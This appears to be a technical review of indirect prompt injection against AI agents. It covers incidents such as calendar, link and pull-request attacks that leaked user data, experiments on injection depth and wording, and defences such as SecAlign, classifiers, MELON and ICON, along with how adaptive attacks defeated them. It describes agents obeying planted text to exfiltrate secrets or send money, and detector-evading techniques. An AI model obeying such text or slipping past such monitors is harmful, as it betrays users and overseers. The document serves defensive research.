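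In February 2026, after both fixes, Yang and colleagues got a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.2 to open an address that contained an invented user's birthday. Their server logged three requests in about five seconds: one for the page the user wanted summarised, one for a page with further instructions, and one with the birthday. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that the rule against changing addresses either didn't cover this case or worked only if the model followed it.

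Data can also leave without any connection to the attacker's server. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that started with an instruction in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. McHugh mentions another calendar-invitation attack that led to control of smart-home devices and surveillance through Zoom.

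Programming agents can leak context in a similar way when they post their results publicly. Elad Meged of Novee Security put commands in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The agent read the description, ran the commands and posted their output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own project leaked secrets this way. One check approved each command because it looked safe, and a separate default setting published the result. Anthropic fixed each version of the attack that Meged reported, but Meged kept finding new ones, the last of which needed no connection to an attacker's server. Meged also found a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, which didn't enforce a restriction its operator had set. Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

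A single click on a link could start a data leak from the consumer version of Copilot. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack in which the link contained the first instruction and the attacker's server sent further instructions after each response, so inspecting the link would not reveal what data the attacker wanted. Copilot's protections against leaks covered only the first request, and the attack could continue after the user closed the chat.

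A later attack, CoSnitch, also started with a link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack could reach Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar if the user had connected them. A related flaw let a web page write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory. Researchers reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and the United Nations University dates Microsoft's patch to 18 August 2026, eight months later. The gap between report and fix was about three to five months for EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and Reprompt. Organisations that use these products may want to disconnect sensitive accounts rather than wait for each fix.

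In one recent case, a supplier rather than a researcher requested private context from an agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer received unusual error messages while an agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The messages contained instructions for the agent to send back the user's login name and e-mail address, along with the agent's task, instructions and list of tools. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's service, which indicates that the messages came from the company's own systems.

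Alibaba confirmed this and said the messages were a measure against automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It said it would stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. But it hasn't explained why the developer could also trigger the message with a single request that carried the tool's identifier.

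## Measuring how exposure to injection changes with each query

An agent that makes 50 environment queries on a task has more chances to read an attacker's text than one that makes five. How much its risk grows depends on how likely it is to encounter the text and how likely it is to follow the text after reading it:

P(attack succeeds) = P(encounter) × P(follow, given an encounter).

A single attack success rate combines how often an agent reads an injection with how often it obeys the ones it reads. An agent that never opens the poisoned e-mail scores 0%, the same as one that reads it and ignores the instructions, but the first agent may obey the next poisoned e-mail it opens.

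### Injected text at different depths

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) measured both probabilities in 20 scenarios. The attacker's goal was to steal calendar data, redirect e-mail, steal files, gain extra permissions or delete data. Each scenario had a user's request and a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi added the attacker's text to the output of one tool, whose position in the sequence is the injection depth. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an e-mail address, appeared in the arguments of a tool call that could do harm.

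The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with at most five turns and 20 trials at each depth. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Depth | Trials that reached the text | Trials that followed it | Follow rate, given an encounter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 67% (44% to 84%) | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 57% (25% to 84%) | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% (8% to 64%) | 10% |
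| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% (0% to 49%) | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% (0% to 79%) | 0% |

Most of the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 happened because the agent never reached the attacker's text. Even if the agent had followed the text as often after reaching it at depth 2 as at depth 1, the success rate would have fallen to 7/20 × 12/18, or 23%. In one scenario, the user asked what meetings they had that week. When the calendar's output contained the attacker's text, the agent e-mailed the attacker. When the text was in the contact list, the next tool in the sequence, the agent answered from the calendar and never saw it.

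The drop from depth 2 to depth 3 has a different cause. The agent reached the text in seven trials at each depth but followed it less often at depth 3. Rashidi suggests that earlier, harmless observations had given the agent a clearer sense of its task, so the attacker's instruction seemed less relevant. The counts are too small to show this, since even the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18). Tasks that lead an agent to a third tool may also differ from the rest in other ways.

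The zeros at depths 4 and 5 provide little evidence, because no task needed a fourth tool. The agent reached depth 4 in only five trials, when it made extra calls. A software error also kept the text from reaching the agent at five combinations of scenario and depth. The results include these cases as non-encounters.

Later queries can therefore still expose an agent to injection. In the four file scenarios, the agent usually had to find a document before reading it, and attacks succeeded in two scenarios at depth 1, three at depth 2 and one at depth 3. If a task requires an agent to read a certain web page at its twentieth query, the agent will also read any injected instructions on that page.

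The attacker's wording, by contrast, affected only the follow rate. At depth 1, the agent followed a plain instruction in 5 of 18 encounters and an instruction that assigned it a new role in 15 of 19. Rashidi reports no significant differences between wordings, but compared each only with the original wording, which claimed authority. Comparing the plain and role-assigning wordings directly, across all 20 trials of each, gives p = 0.004.

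### A model that called fewer tools

Rashidi repeated the depth experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded at any depth. At depth 1, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials, so it never received the injected text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't follow the attacker's instruction.

Haiku seems more resistant to injected text than GPT-4o-mini. If it had followed injected text as often as GPT-4o-mini did, about seven of the attacks in its 11 encounters would have succeeded. This suggests that, contrary to Rashidi's warning, Haiku's attack success rate would not move toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to call tools every time. With only 11 encounters, however, Haiku's true follow rate could still be as high as 26%.

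The experiment provides almost no evidence about how Haiku handles text at greater depths. Of all 120 trials, including those without an injection, Haiku made two or more tool calls in only 18. In the data-deletion scenarios at depth 1, it called no tools and declined, said it lacked permission or recommended manual steps. A developer can't rely on that protection in an agent that has to use tools.

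### Why the turn cap made little difference

Rashidi also ran GPT-4o-mini with caps of three and seven turns. At depth 1, attacks succeeded in 60% of trials with a cap of three or five and 65% with a cap of seven, a difference of one trial. At depths 2 and 3, the rates were 20% and 10% with every cap. (A diagram in the paper gives 10% for a cap of three at depth 1, but the results table and the trial counts give 60%.)

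Rashidi concludes that the turn cap is not a security control. This conclusion holds for these tasks, which needed only three tools and often ended after one call. Even the lowest cap therefore rarely stopped the agent from reading anything. Rashidi acknowledges that longer tasks might give a different result.

A higher cap increases exposure only if the agent uses the extra queries to read new material from outsiders. In the WebShop experiment with a doubled cap, for example, one model often alternated between the same two actions, and reopening a page doesn't expose the agent to a new attacker. A developer should therefore count the distinct pieces of outside text an agent reads, as well as its queries.

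### Cleaning only the first observation

Of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the depth experiment, 12 (67%) were at depth 1. Rashidi proposes screening the first observation as a low-overhead defence, since the amount of screening doesn't grow with the length of the task, and recommends also screening the second for tasks that involve files.

The 67% figure assumes a perfect filter and an attacker who places text at each depth equally often. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose a later position. Attacks at depth 2 or 3 succeeded in five of the 20 scenarios, while attacks at any depth succeeded in 15. An attacker who could write to both later tools might therefore still succeed in about a quarter of the scenarios when the first observation is clean. Attacks at depth 2 alone succeeded in three of the four file scenarios.

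Rashidi treats 15 of 20 scenarios, or 75%, as the upper limit for an attacker who injects text into every tool's output. The wording experiment shows that this limit is too low. The original wording worked in only two of the four deletion scenarios at any depth, but the role-assigning version worked in three. At least 16 of the 20 scenarios were therefore vulnerable to one of the texts tested.

### When a harmless request comes first

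An agent's chance of following an instruction can also depend on what it has just agreed to do. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking ReAct Agents* with 510 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a single harmful action. They added a small, unrelated request, such as a simple sum, to the injected text. They called this a foot-in-the-door attack, after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

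The first two columns of results give the published success rates, which leave out invalid outputs. The last two count those outputs as failures. The figures with a harmless request are averages over eight such requests.

| Model | Injection alone | With a harmless request | Injection alone, all runs | With a harmless request, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 30.3% | 66.2% | 24% | 54% |
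| Llama 3 70B | 57.5% | 93.8% | 40% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 91.6% | 36% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 54.1% | 8% | 52% |

The harmless request raised the success rate on every model. For Llama 3.1, the published figures understate the effect, because the share of valid outputs also rose, from 51% to 89%.

Nakash and colleagues attribute the effect to the ReAct loop. Once the agent has written a thought that names an action, it usually carries out the action without reconsidering. When the researchers inserted a thought that committed the agent to both the harmless and the harmful request, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on all four models. The success rate was also 13 percentage points higher when the harmless request came first in the text.

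The effect was much weaker when the agent had no tool for the harmless request. Average success across the eight requests and four models rose only from 41.9% to 47.0%, and success fell slightly on both Llama models. The 15-point gain that the paper reports for this case comes from the calculator request, which had the highest average.

This experiment shows that following one instruction can make the next harmful action more likely. Both requests arrived in the same observation, so it doesn't test whether reading one poisoned page makes an agent more vulnerable to the next. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ today.

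The researchers also had a separate model judge whether it was safe to continue after each thought that followed an observation. This cut the success rate of the calculator version from 65.5–96.0% to 2.0–12.7%. But the judge flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts, and the chance of at least one such error grows with each query. If the errors were independent, the judge would interrupt 83% (1 − 0.84¹⁰) of harmless tasks with ten observations.

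### Adding up the risk

If each of n observations has an independent probability p of leading to a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 2% of the web pages an agent reads contain an injection, and the agent follows 5% of the injections it reads. Then the probability that any one page hijacks the agent is p = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. An agent that reads n = 10 pages has a 1.0% chance of being hijacked, and one that reads 50 has a 4.9% chance. Only observations that an outsider could have written count toward n, so a query to a trusted calculator does not increase n.

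Observations are rarely independent, though, and tests with repeated attacks show how far off the formula can be. The table uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Success measured | Success predicted by the formula |
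|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The formula overestimates the risk of compromise in every row. One likely reason is that it uses an average p, while p varies between cases. If half of all tasks have a 10% risk per exposure and the other half have none, the average is 5%. After 100 exposures, the formula predicts that 99% of tasks would be compromised, but only about half would be.

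These were separate attempts, not successive observations in one run. But the same problem arises when an agent reads several pages by one attacker, because a model that ignores the injected text on the first page will probably ignore similar text on the others.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. It counts each observation once, but injected text stays in the context and can influence any later step. Two passages that are harmless alone may work as an attack when combined. An agent that has carried out one of the attacker's requests may be more likely to carry out another, as in the foot-in-the-door experiment.

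Injection outcomes can also be correlated across users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of following the e-mail's instructions, about ten would. If the agents use the same model in similar ways, the number could be closer to zero or a thousand.

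### Attacks spread over long tasks

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single injected message with injections spread over several turns. The multi-turn attack breaks the harmful task into separate tool calls and links them to the user's task through plausible intermediate steps. For example, an agent adding a calendar event might be led to search the user's e-mail and then send a message.

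| Model | Single message | Several turns | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

On GPT-4o, the attack's success rate rose to about 80% as the limit on attack turns increased to five. But the attacker was a program that could see what the agent did and rewrite its text between turns, while the single message was a standard one from AgentDojo. The higher rates could therefore come from better-written attacks as well as from more encounters. An attacker who plants text on a web page and can't watch the agent would probably do worse.

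Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can't adapt their attack during a run in *Blocking at the Boundary*. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks that took about 25 tool calls. For each task, a program analyzed a recording of a normal run, wrote an injection to fit that run and planted it before the agent started again. If the attack failed, the program could design a new one for another run.

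In one task, the agent had to check refunds for a shop. The response to its first refund included a false note that the payment processor had returned an earlier refund to another customer. The agent compared the order, amount and recipient with genuine records, accepted the claim and sent $3,612.59 that the shop didn't owe. It made this payment three significant steps after reading the note and listed it in an otherwise complete report.

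The researchers kept 479 successful attacks after human review. Two steps contributed to the harm in 62 of them, three in 237, and four or more in 180. In 387 cases, the agent also completed the user's task. A test that checks only the agent's next action, or only whether it finished its task, would miss many of these attacks.

The researchers selected the 479 cases because the attacks worked, so the cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. The program found at least one successful attack for each of the 320 normal runs recorded for each agent, but it had detailed knowledge of the task and could try several goals and several places for the text. An attacker who knows only that some agent may read a page has much less information.

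Spreading an attack over several turns doesn't help against every kind of defence. *ROPE* (2026), which enforces rules about where the values in a tool call come from, reports no successes for AgentLAB's multi-turn attacks on three models. The attacks fail because spreading them out changes when the agent reads the text, but not where a value comes from.

### Measuring exposure in another agent

To measure the effect of depth, a tester needs tasks that the agent can't finish without reading the observation at each position. For example, a ten-document task could put one necessary fact in each document. The tester can then run every task with the same injected text in the first, fifth and tenth documents in separate runs. This avoids the main weakness of Rashidi's experiment, in which the agent often didn't need the observations at later positions to finish the task.

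The tester should record an encounter only when the injected text enters the context. A canary beside the text makes this easy to check. Rashidi inferred encounters from the number of tool calls, but that inference can be wrong when an agent calls tools out of order. The tester should keep logging until the run ends, since the harmful action may come many steps after the encounter.

Measuring follow rates takes far more encounters than Rashidi had at the later depths. If an agent follows the text in about half of its encounters, measuring the rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 encounters at each depth. This need not be expensive for small models, since all 460 of Rashidi's trials cost 36 cents in total.

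A test of the query cap should include one cap low enough to cut some runs short and one high enough to let the agent explore. At each cap, the tester should record how many tasks the agent completed, how many distinct outside texts it read, and in how many runs it did something harmful. The tester can measure cumulative risk directly by using runs with several injected observations, without assuming that each injection succeeds or fails independently. The number and placement of injections should match what the agent is likely to encounter in use, because a test with an injection on every page represents a much more hostile environment than most agents face.

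## Training models to resist injected instructions and filtering for them

Most useful agents have to read text from strangers, so developers can't prevent all exposure to injected instructions. They can try to stop the agent from following those instructions, either by training the model to ignore them or by adding a checker that looks for signs of an attack. Neither method limits what the agent can do, so an attack that gets past these defenses can still do its full damage.

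### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow the instruction from the higher-ranked role when two conflict, using the ranking described in the first section. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had this training, and found that a hand-written injection succeeded 1% of the time. They couldn't run their strongest attacks, which use a program to optimise the injected text, because those attacks need access to the model's weights.

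*StruQ* (2024) and SecAlign train open models, so their training examples are public. Both build these examples automatically from ordinary question-and-answer data. Suppose the designer's instruction is "What day is the meeting?" and the data reads "The meeting is on Tuesday. What is the capital of Peru?" The question about Peru, taken from an unrelated example, serves as the injection, and the model should answer "Tuesday", not "Lima".

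StruQ separates the instruction from the data with special markers, and a program removes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. About half of the training examples contain no attack, which helps the model stay useful. The rest contain a stray instruction, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. Training raises the probability of the right answer:

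loss = −log p(preferred answer).

This formula doesn't mention the answer the attacker wants. A language model can write so many different answers that making "Tuesday" more likely may do little to make "Lima" less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, using a standard method for teaching models human preferences:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))]).

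Here p₀ is the probability before this training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is 0.1. At the start, p equals p₀ for both answers, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves "Tuesday" as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of "Lima" by 30, the loss falls to −log σ(3), or about 0.05. The comparison with p₀ discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

The table shows how often the strongest optimised attack succeeded in Chen and colleagues' tests.

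| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. In StruQ's own tests on two older models, most hand-written attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, while the strongest optimised attack succeeded 56% to 58% of the time. Neither method greatly reduced the quality of ordinary answers, as judged by another model. SecAlign caused no measurable loss on the two models in the table, and StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points.

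Each of the 208 cases in these tests was a single request with some data attached, not an agent task. An attack usually counted as successful if it made the model print a certain word. Agents read longer texts and have tools they can be tricked into misusing. In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), a SecAlign-trained model that was given a tool and a planted secret leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials.

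Training may also protect one part of the context better than another. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% in retrieved text. The paper's method trains the model on attacks presented in different ways and rewards it for reaching the right answer from the genuine evidence. On school mathematics problems, it cut the success rate of attacks in retrieved text from 65.5% to 6.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters. The model still solved 78% to 82% of the problems when there was no attack. When the model was trained on both retrieved text and tool output, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time on average across all the presentations tested.

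A model can have a low attack success rate because it perceives that a command came from a web page or because it has memorised what common attacks look like. Ye and colleagues draw this distinction, which matters because a model that perceives the source should also resist attacks it has never seen, while memorisation only helps against attacks that resemble the training examples. They found that models judge who is speaking largely by style, which suggests that current training mostly produces memorisation.

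### Classifiers that read incoming text

A classifier can check each tool result before the agent reads it. Many of these classifiers are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known injections. They work with any agent, including one whose model the developer can't retrain.

False alarms are the main drawback of filtering, because harmless text is far more common than attacks. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results, of which ten contain an injection. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 109 alarms, and only one in 12 is real. If each alarm stops a task, the classifier interrupts about 100 legitimate tasks to prevent nine attacks. Sending flagged text to a larger model for a second opinion helps, but such a check takes about a second per item, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just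 the Injection* (2026).

Nasr and colleagues measured how classifiers affect an agent's performance on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 72 of them without a defence but only 38 with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. With PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, it completed 70. But PromptGuard lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack only from 30% to 26%, while PIGuard lowered it to zero.

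Classifiers can also fail because they were trained on the wrong sort of text. *INFUSE* reports that those built to keep chat conversations safe did poorly on injections planted in an agent's environment. An instruction to forward an invoice contains nothing offensive or dangerous, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. A detector built for injections can do much better. The one Rahman and Kim tried flagged every reworded version of their attack and raised no false alarms, although they hadn't reworded the attack to evade the detector.

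### Detectors that read the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may reveal that it is about to follow an injection. *ARGUS* trains a simple classifier, or probe, to detect this in models that take more than text as input. *ARGUS* (2025) starts with a prompt that contains an injection and adds either the answer the user wants or the answer the attacker wants. It records the activations a for both versions and fits

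P(following the attacker) = σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights also define a direction in the model's activations, and pushing the activations the opposite way during use steers the model back toward the user's request.

Probes for multi-step agents have reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that simple conversation statistics, mainly how far the run had progressed, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on six text agents without any information about what the text meant.

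The usual test of a probe for injected instructions takes its harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked runs, so a probe can score well without recognizing the injection itself. If the tester always plants the injection in the third tool result, a probe that flags the third result in every run will get a perfect score, but in real use it would flag a great deal of harmless text. To rule this out, a tester can compare attacked and clean runs at the same step, with tool results of similar length and format.

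### Rerunning the agent without the user's task

*MELON* (2025) doesn't look for suspicious wording. It relies on the observation that an agent under attack acts less on the user's request and more on the attacker's. The method runs the agent twice:

1. The agent works on the user's request as usual, and the program records its tool calls.
2. The program replaces the request with a neutral one, to summarise what the tools returned, and runs the agent again.
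3. If a tool call from the original run also appears in the second, the program flags an attack.

In the earlier example, the agent doesn't need the booking tool to summarise the dentist's reviews. If it calls the tool in both runs, an instruction in a review is the likely cause.

The same logic can cause false alarms. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a file, the agent might start on the list in the second run too, and the program would flag calls that the user wanted. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, MELON lowered the number of ordinary tasks completed from 72 to 56 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70 to 64 with GPT-5 Mini. It stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on these two models. With Llama 3.3 70B, 23% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 35% without MELON. MELON also requires extra model calls on every task, even when there is no attack.

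Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *CausalArmor* but try to avoid this constant overhead. When the agent is about to take a sensitive action, their program leaves out the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn to measure how much each supports the action. It cleans a piece of text only if that text influences the action more than the user's request does. They report that this matched the security of more aggressive defences on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, with less harm to speed and task completion.

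### Correcting the model during use

*ICON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove the injection's influence and let the agent continue, rather than end the task after an alarm. The method is based on the observation that a successful injection makes the model concentrate its attention on a few words of the context. Attention means the weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one.

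ICON measures concentration with entropy, which is high when the weights are spread out and low when a few words receive most of the weight. For each part of the model that computes attention (an attention head),

focus = 1 − average of (entropy of the weights / log N),

where N is the number of tokens in the context and the average covers every token the model writes. With 1,000 tokens, spreading attention evenly over all of them gives a focus of 0. Spreading it evenly over just ten gives 1 − log 10/log 1,000, or 0.67, and putting it all on one gives 1.

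ICON uses a small neural network to detect attacks from the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropy in selected attention heads. If it detects an attack, ICON reduces the largest attention weights in the suspicious heads, which shifts attention to the rest of the context. The detector trains in under two minutes on 255 examples.

The table averages the published results for three text models of about 8 billion parameters, each tested under three types of attack. With no attack and no defence, these models completed 41.5% of tasks on average.

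| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 24.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.6% | 31.4% |
| MELON | 2.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (separate detector) | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| ICON | 0.3% | 33.1% |

ICON blocked nearly as many attacks as the separate detector, and the agent's task completion rate was about eight percentage points higher, a relative gain of a third. The paper's headline gain of more than 50% fits its tests on models that read images, where completion rose from 28.8% with a detector to 47.2% with ICON. Repeating the user's request kept completion almost as high as ICON did and added practically no overhead, but it let through far more attacks.

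ICON's detector caught 97% to 98% of attacks in AgentDojo and 80% to 85% in InjecAgent, two benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. The main results omit its false alarm rate and the number of tasks agents completed with ICON when there was no attack, so they don't show how much it interferes with ordinary use. ICON also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used with most commercial models unless the vendor installs it.

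### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injections and other misuse. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

For the agent defences, they used the search program described earlier, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column counts only the scenarios in which the program succeeded.

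| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
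| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard held up best, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt it would hold up as well if its operator lowered its false alarm rate to a practical level.

Training models against known attacks did not reliably protect them from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense. An adaptive attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Against Meta SecAlign, Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, 5% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones succeeded. Training did make the model harder to attack. Attacks took a median of 37 attempts, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was trained from.

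The defences failed for related reasons. Successful injections often read like a routine part of the user's task, so a classifier could catch them only by also flagging much ordinary business text. Models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones that didn't resemble them. MELON detects an injection only if the agent makes the same harmful call in both runs, and the program found text that triggered the call only in the real run. This worked in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the program had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it was given a description of how MELON worked.

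The underlying model also made a large difference. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but 75% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, taking a median of 58 attempts. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would succeed more often.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants and the program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the program made only one search.

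ICON's main tests don't include an attacker who can use its detector's score to revise the text, as Nasr and colleagues' program could with the classifiers. Until someone runs that test, ICON's 0.3% rate is comparable to the low rates that other defences reported before attackers adapted to them.

### Published rates for recent models

AI companies now train their models to resist injections and publish some of the results. As of early December 2026, a web search by name found no system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table relies mainly on their predecessors. For Gemini 4, it uses the December tracker from the security company Gray Swan, described in the section on tool output. Most of the Claude figures come from accounts of Anthropic's system cards by VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026).

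| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
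| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated injection attempts | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Even a single model's resistance varies with the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack on coding tasks, but some attacks succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen.

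A rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

This formula tends to overestimate the risk, as the earlier comparison with measured rates showed, but it can reveal an ambiguity in a published figure. Digital Applied gives 0.41% for Fable 5 with 200 attempts per scenario but doesn't specify what the percentage counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is very hard to attack on these tasks. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

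### When these defences are worth using

Training and filtering require little or no redesign of the agent. A developer can switch to a more resistant model or put a classifier in front of the current one without removing any tools or asking the user for more approvals. Among the defences that *INFUSE* compares, giving the agent stricter instructions was the most effective single change, although the effect on task completion varied between models.

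They also stop many of the attacks agents are likely to meet. Most attackers reuse known techniques, and a stranger who plants text on a web page usually can't watch the agent and revise the text hundreds of times, as Nasr and colleagues' program did. But an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on their own copy first. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defence.

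Vendors can update these defences as new attacks appear. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its browser agent through internal testing, then released a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

Combining defences can help, but multiplying their failure rates underestimates the risk. If a model follows 5% of injections and a classifier misses 20%, 1% would succeed only if the two failed independently. An attacker who knows about both will look for text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several detectors. A developer should therefore run adaptive attacks on the complete agent with every defence on, and run ordinary tasks on the same setup to count false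 alarms.

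## Limiting what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by rewording an injection that a model has already ignored. The agent in the study had to summarise a web page. It held an invented secret, had instructions to send it only to one trusted server, and could take a single action, either posting data to a web address or replying to the user. A trial counted as a leak only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and gave it away when the page contained the injection.

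Ten types of openly worded attack all failed against GPT-4o, in 20 trials each. The researchers then disguised the same leak as routine housekeeping. One such request, which asked the agent to add the secret to its summary as a checksum (a short code for detecting errors), worked in all 20 trials. Five reworded versions of the checksum request, each run ten times, had success rates from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of the five would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. But 13 pages that replaced the checksum with new pretexts failed in all 130 trials.

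All six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and rewording the attacks made almost no difference to one of them. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 attempts, but the experiment couldn't show why. The comparison of defences is still useful, because the two that worked don't rely on the model recognising an attack. The table shows how often reworded attacks succeeded against an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B.

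| Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for text from the web | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | 32.5% |
| One model plans, another reads the page | 0% |
| Only approved destinations | 0% |

Rahman and Kim advise against ranking the first three because each rate comes from a single run of about 80 trials. In a separate check, the SecAlign model stopped an ordinary injection in all 20 trials, so its training worked but didn't carry over to these attacks.

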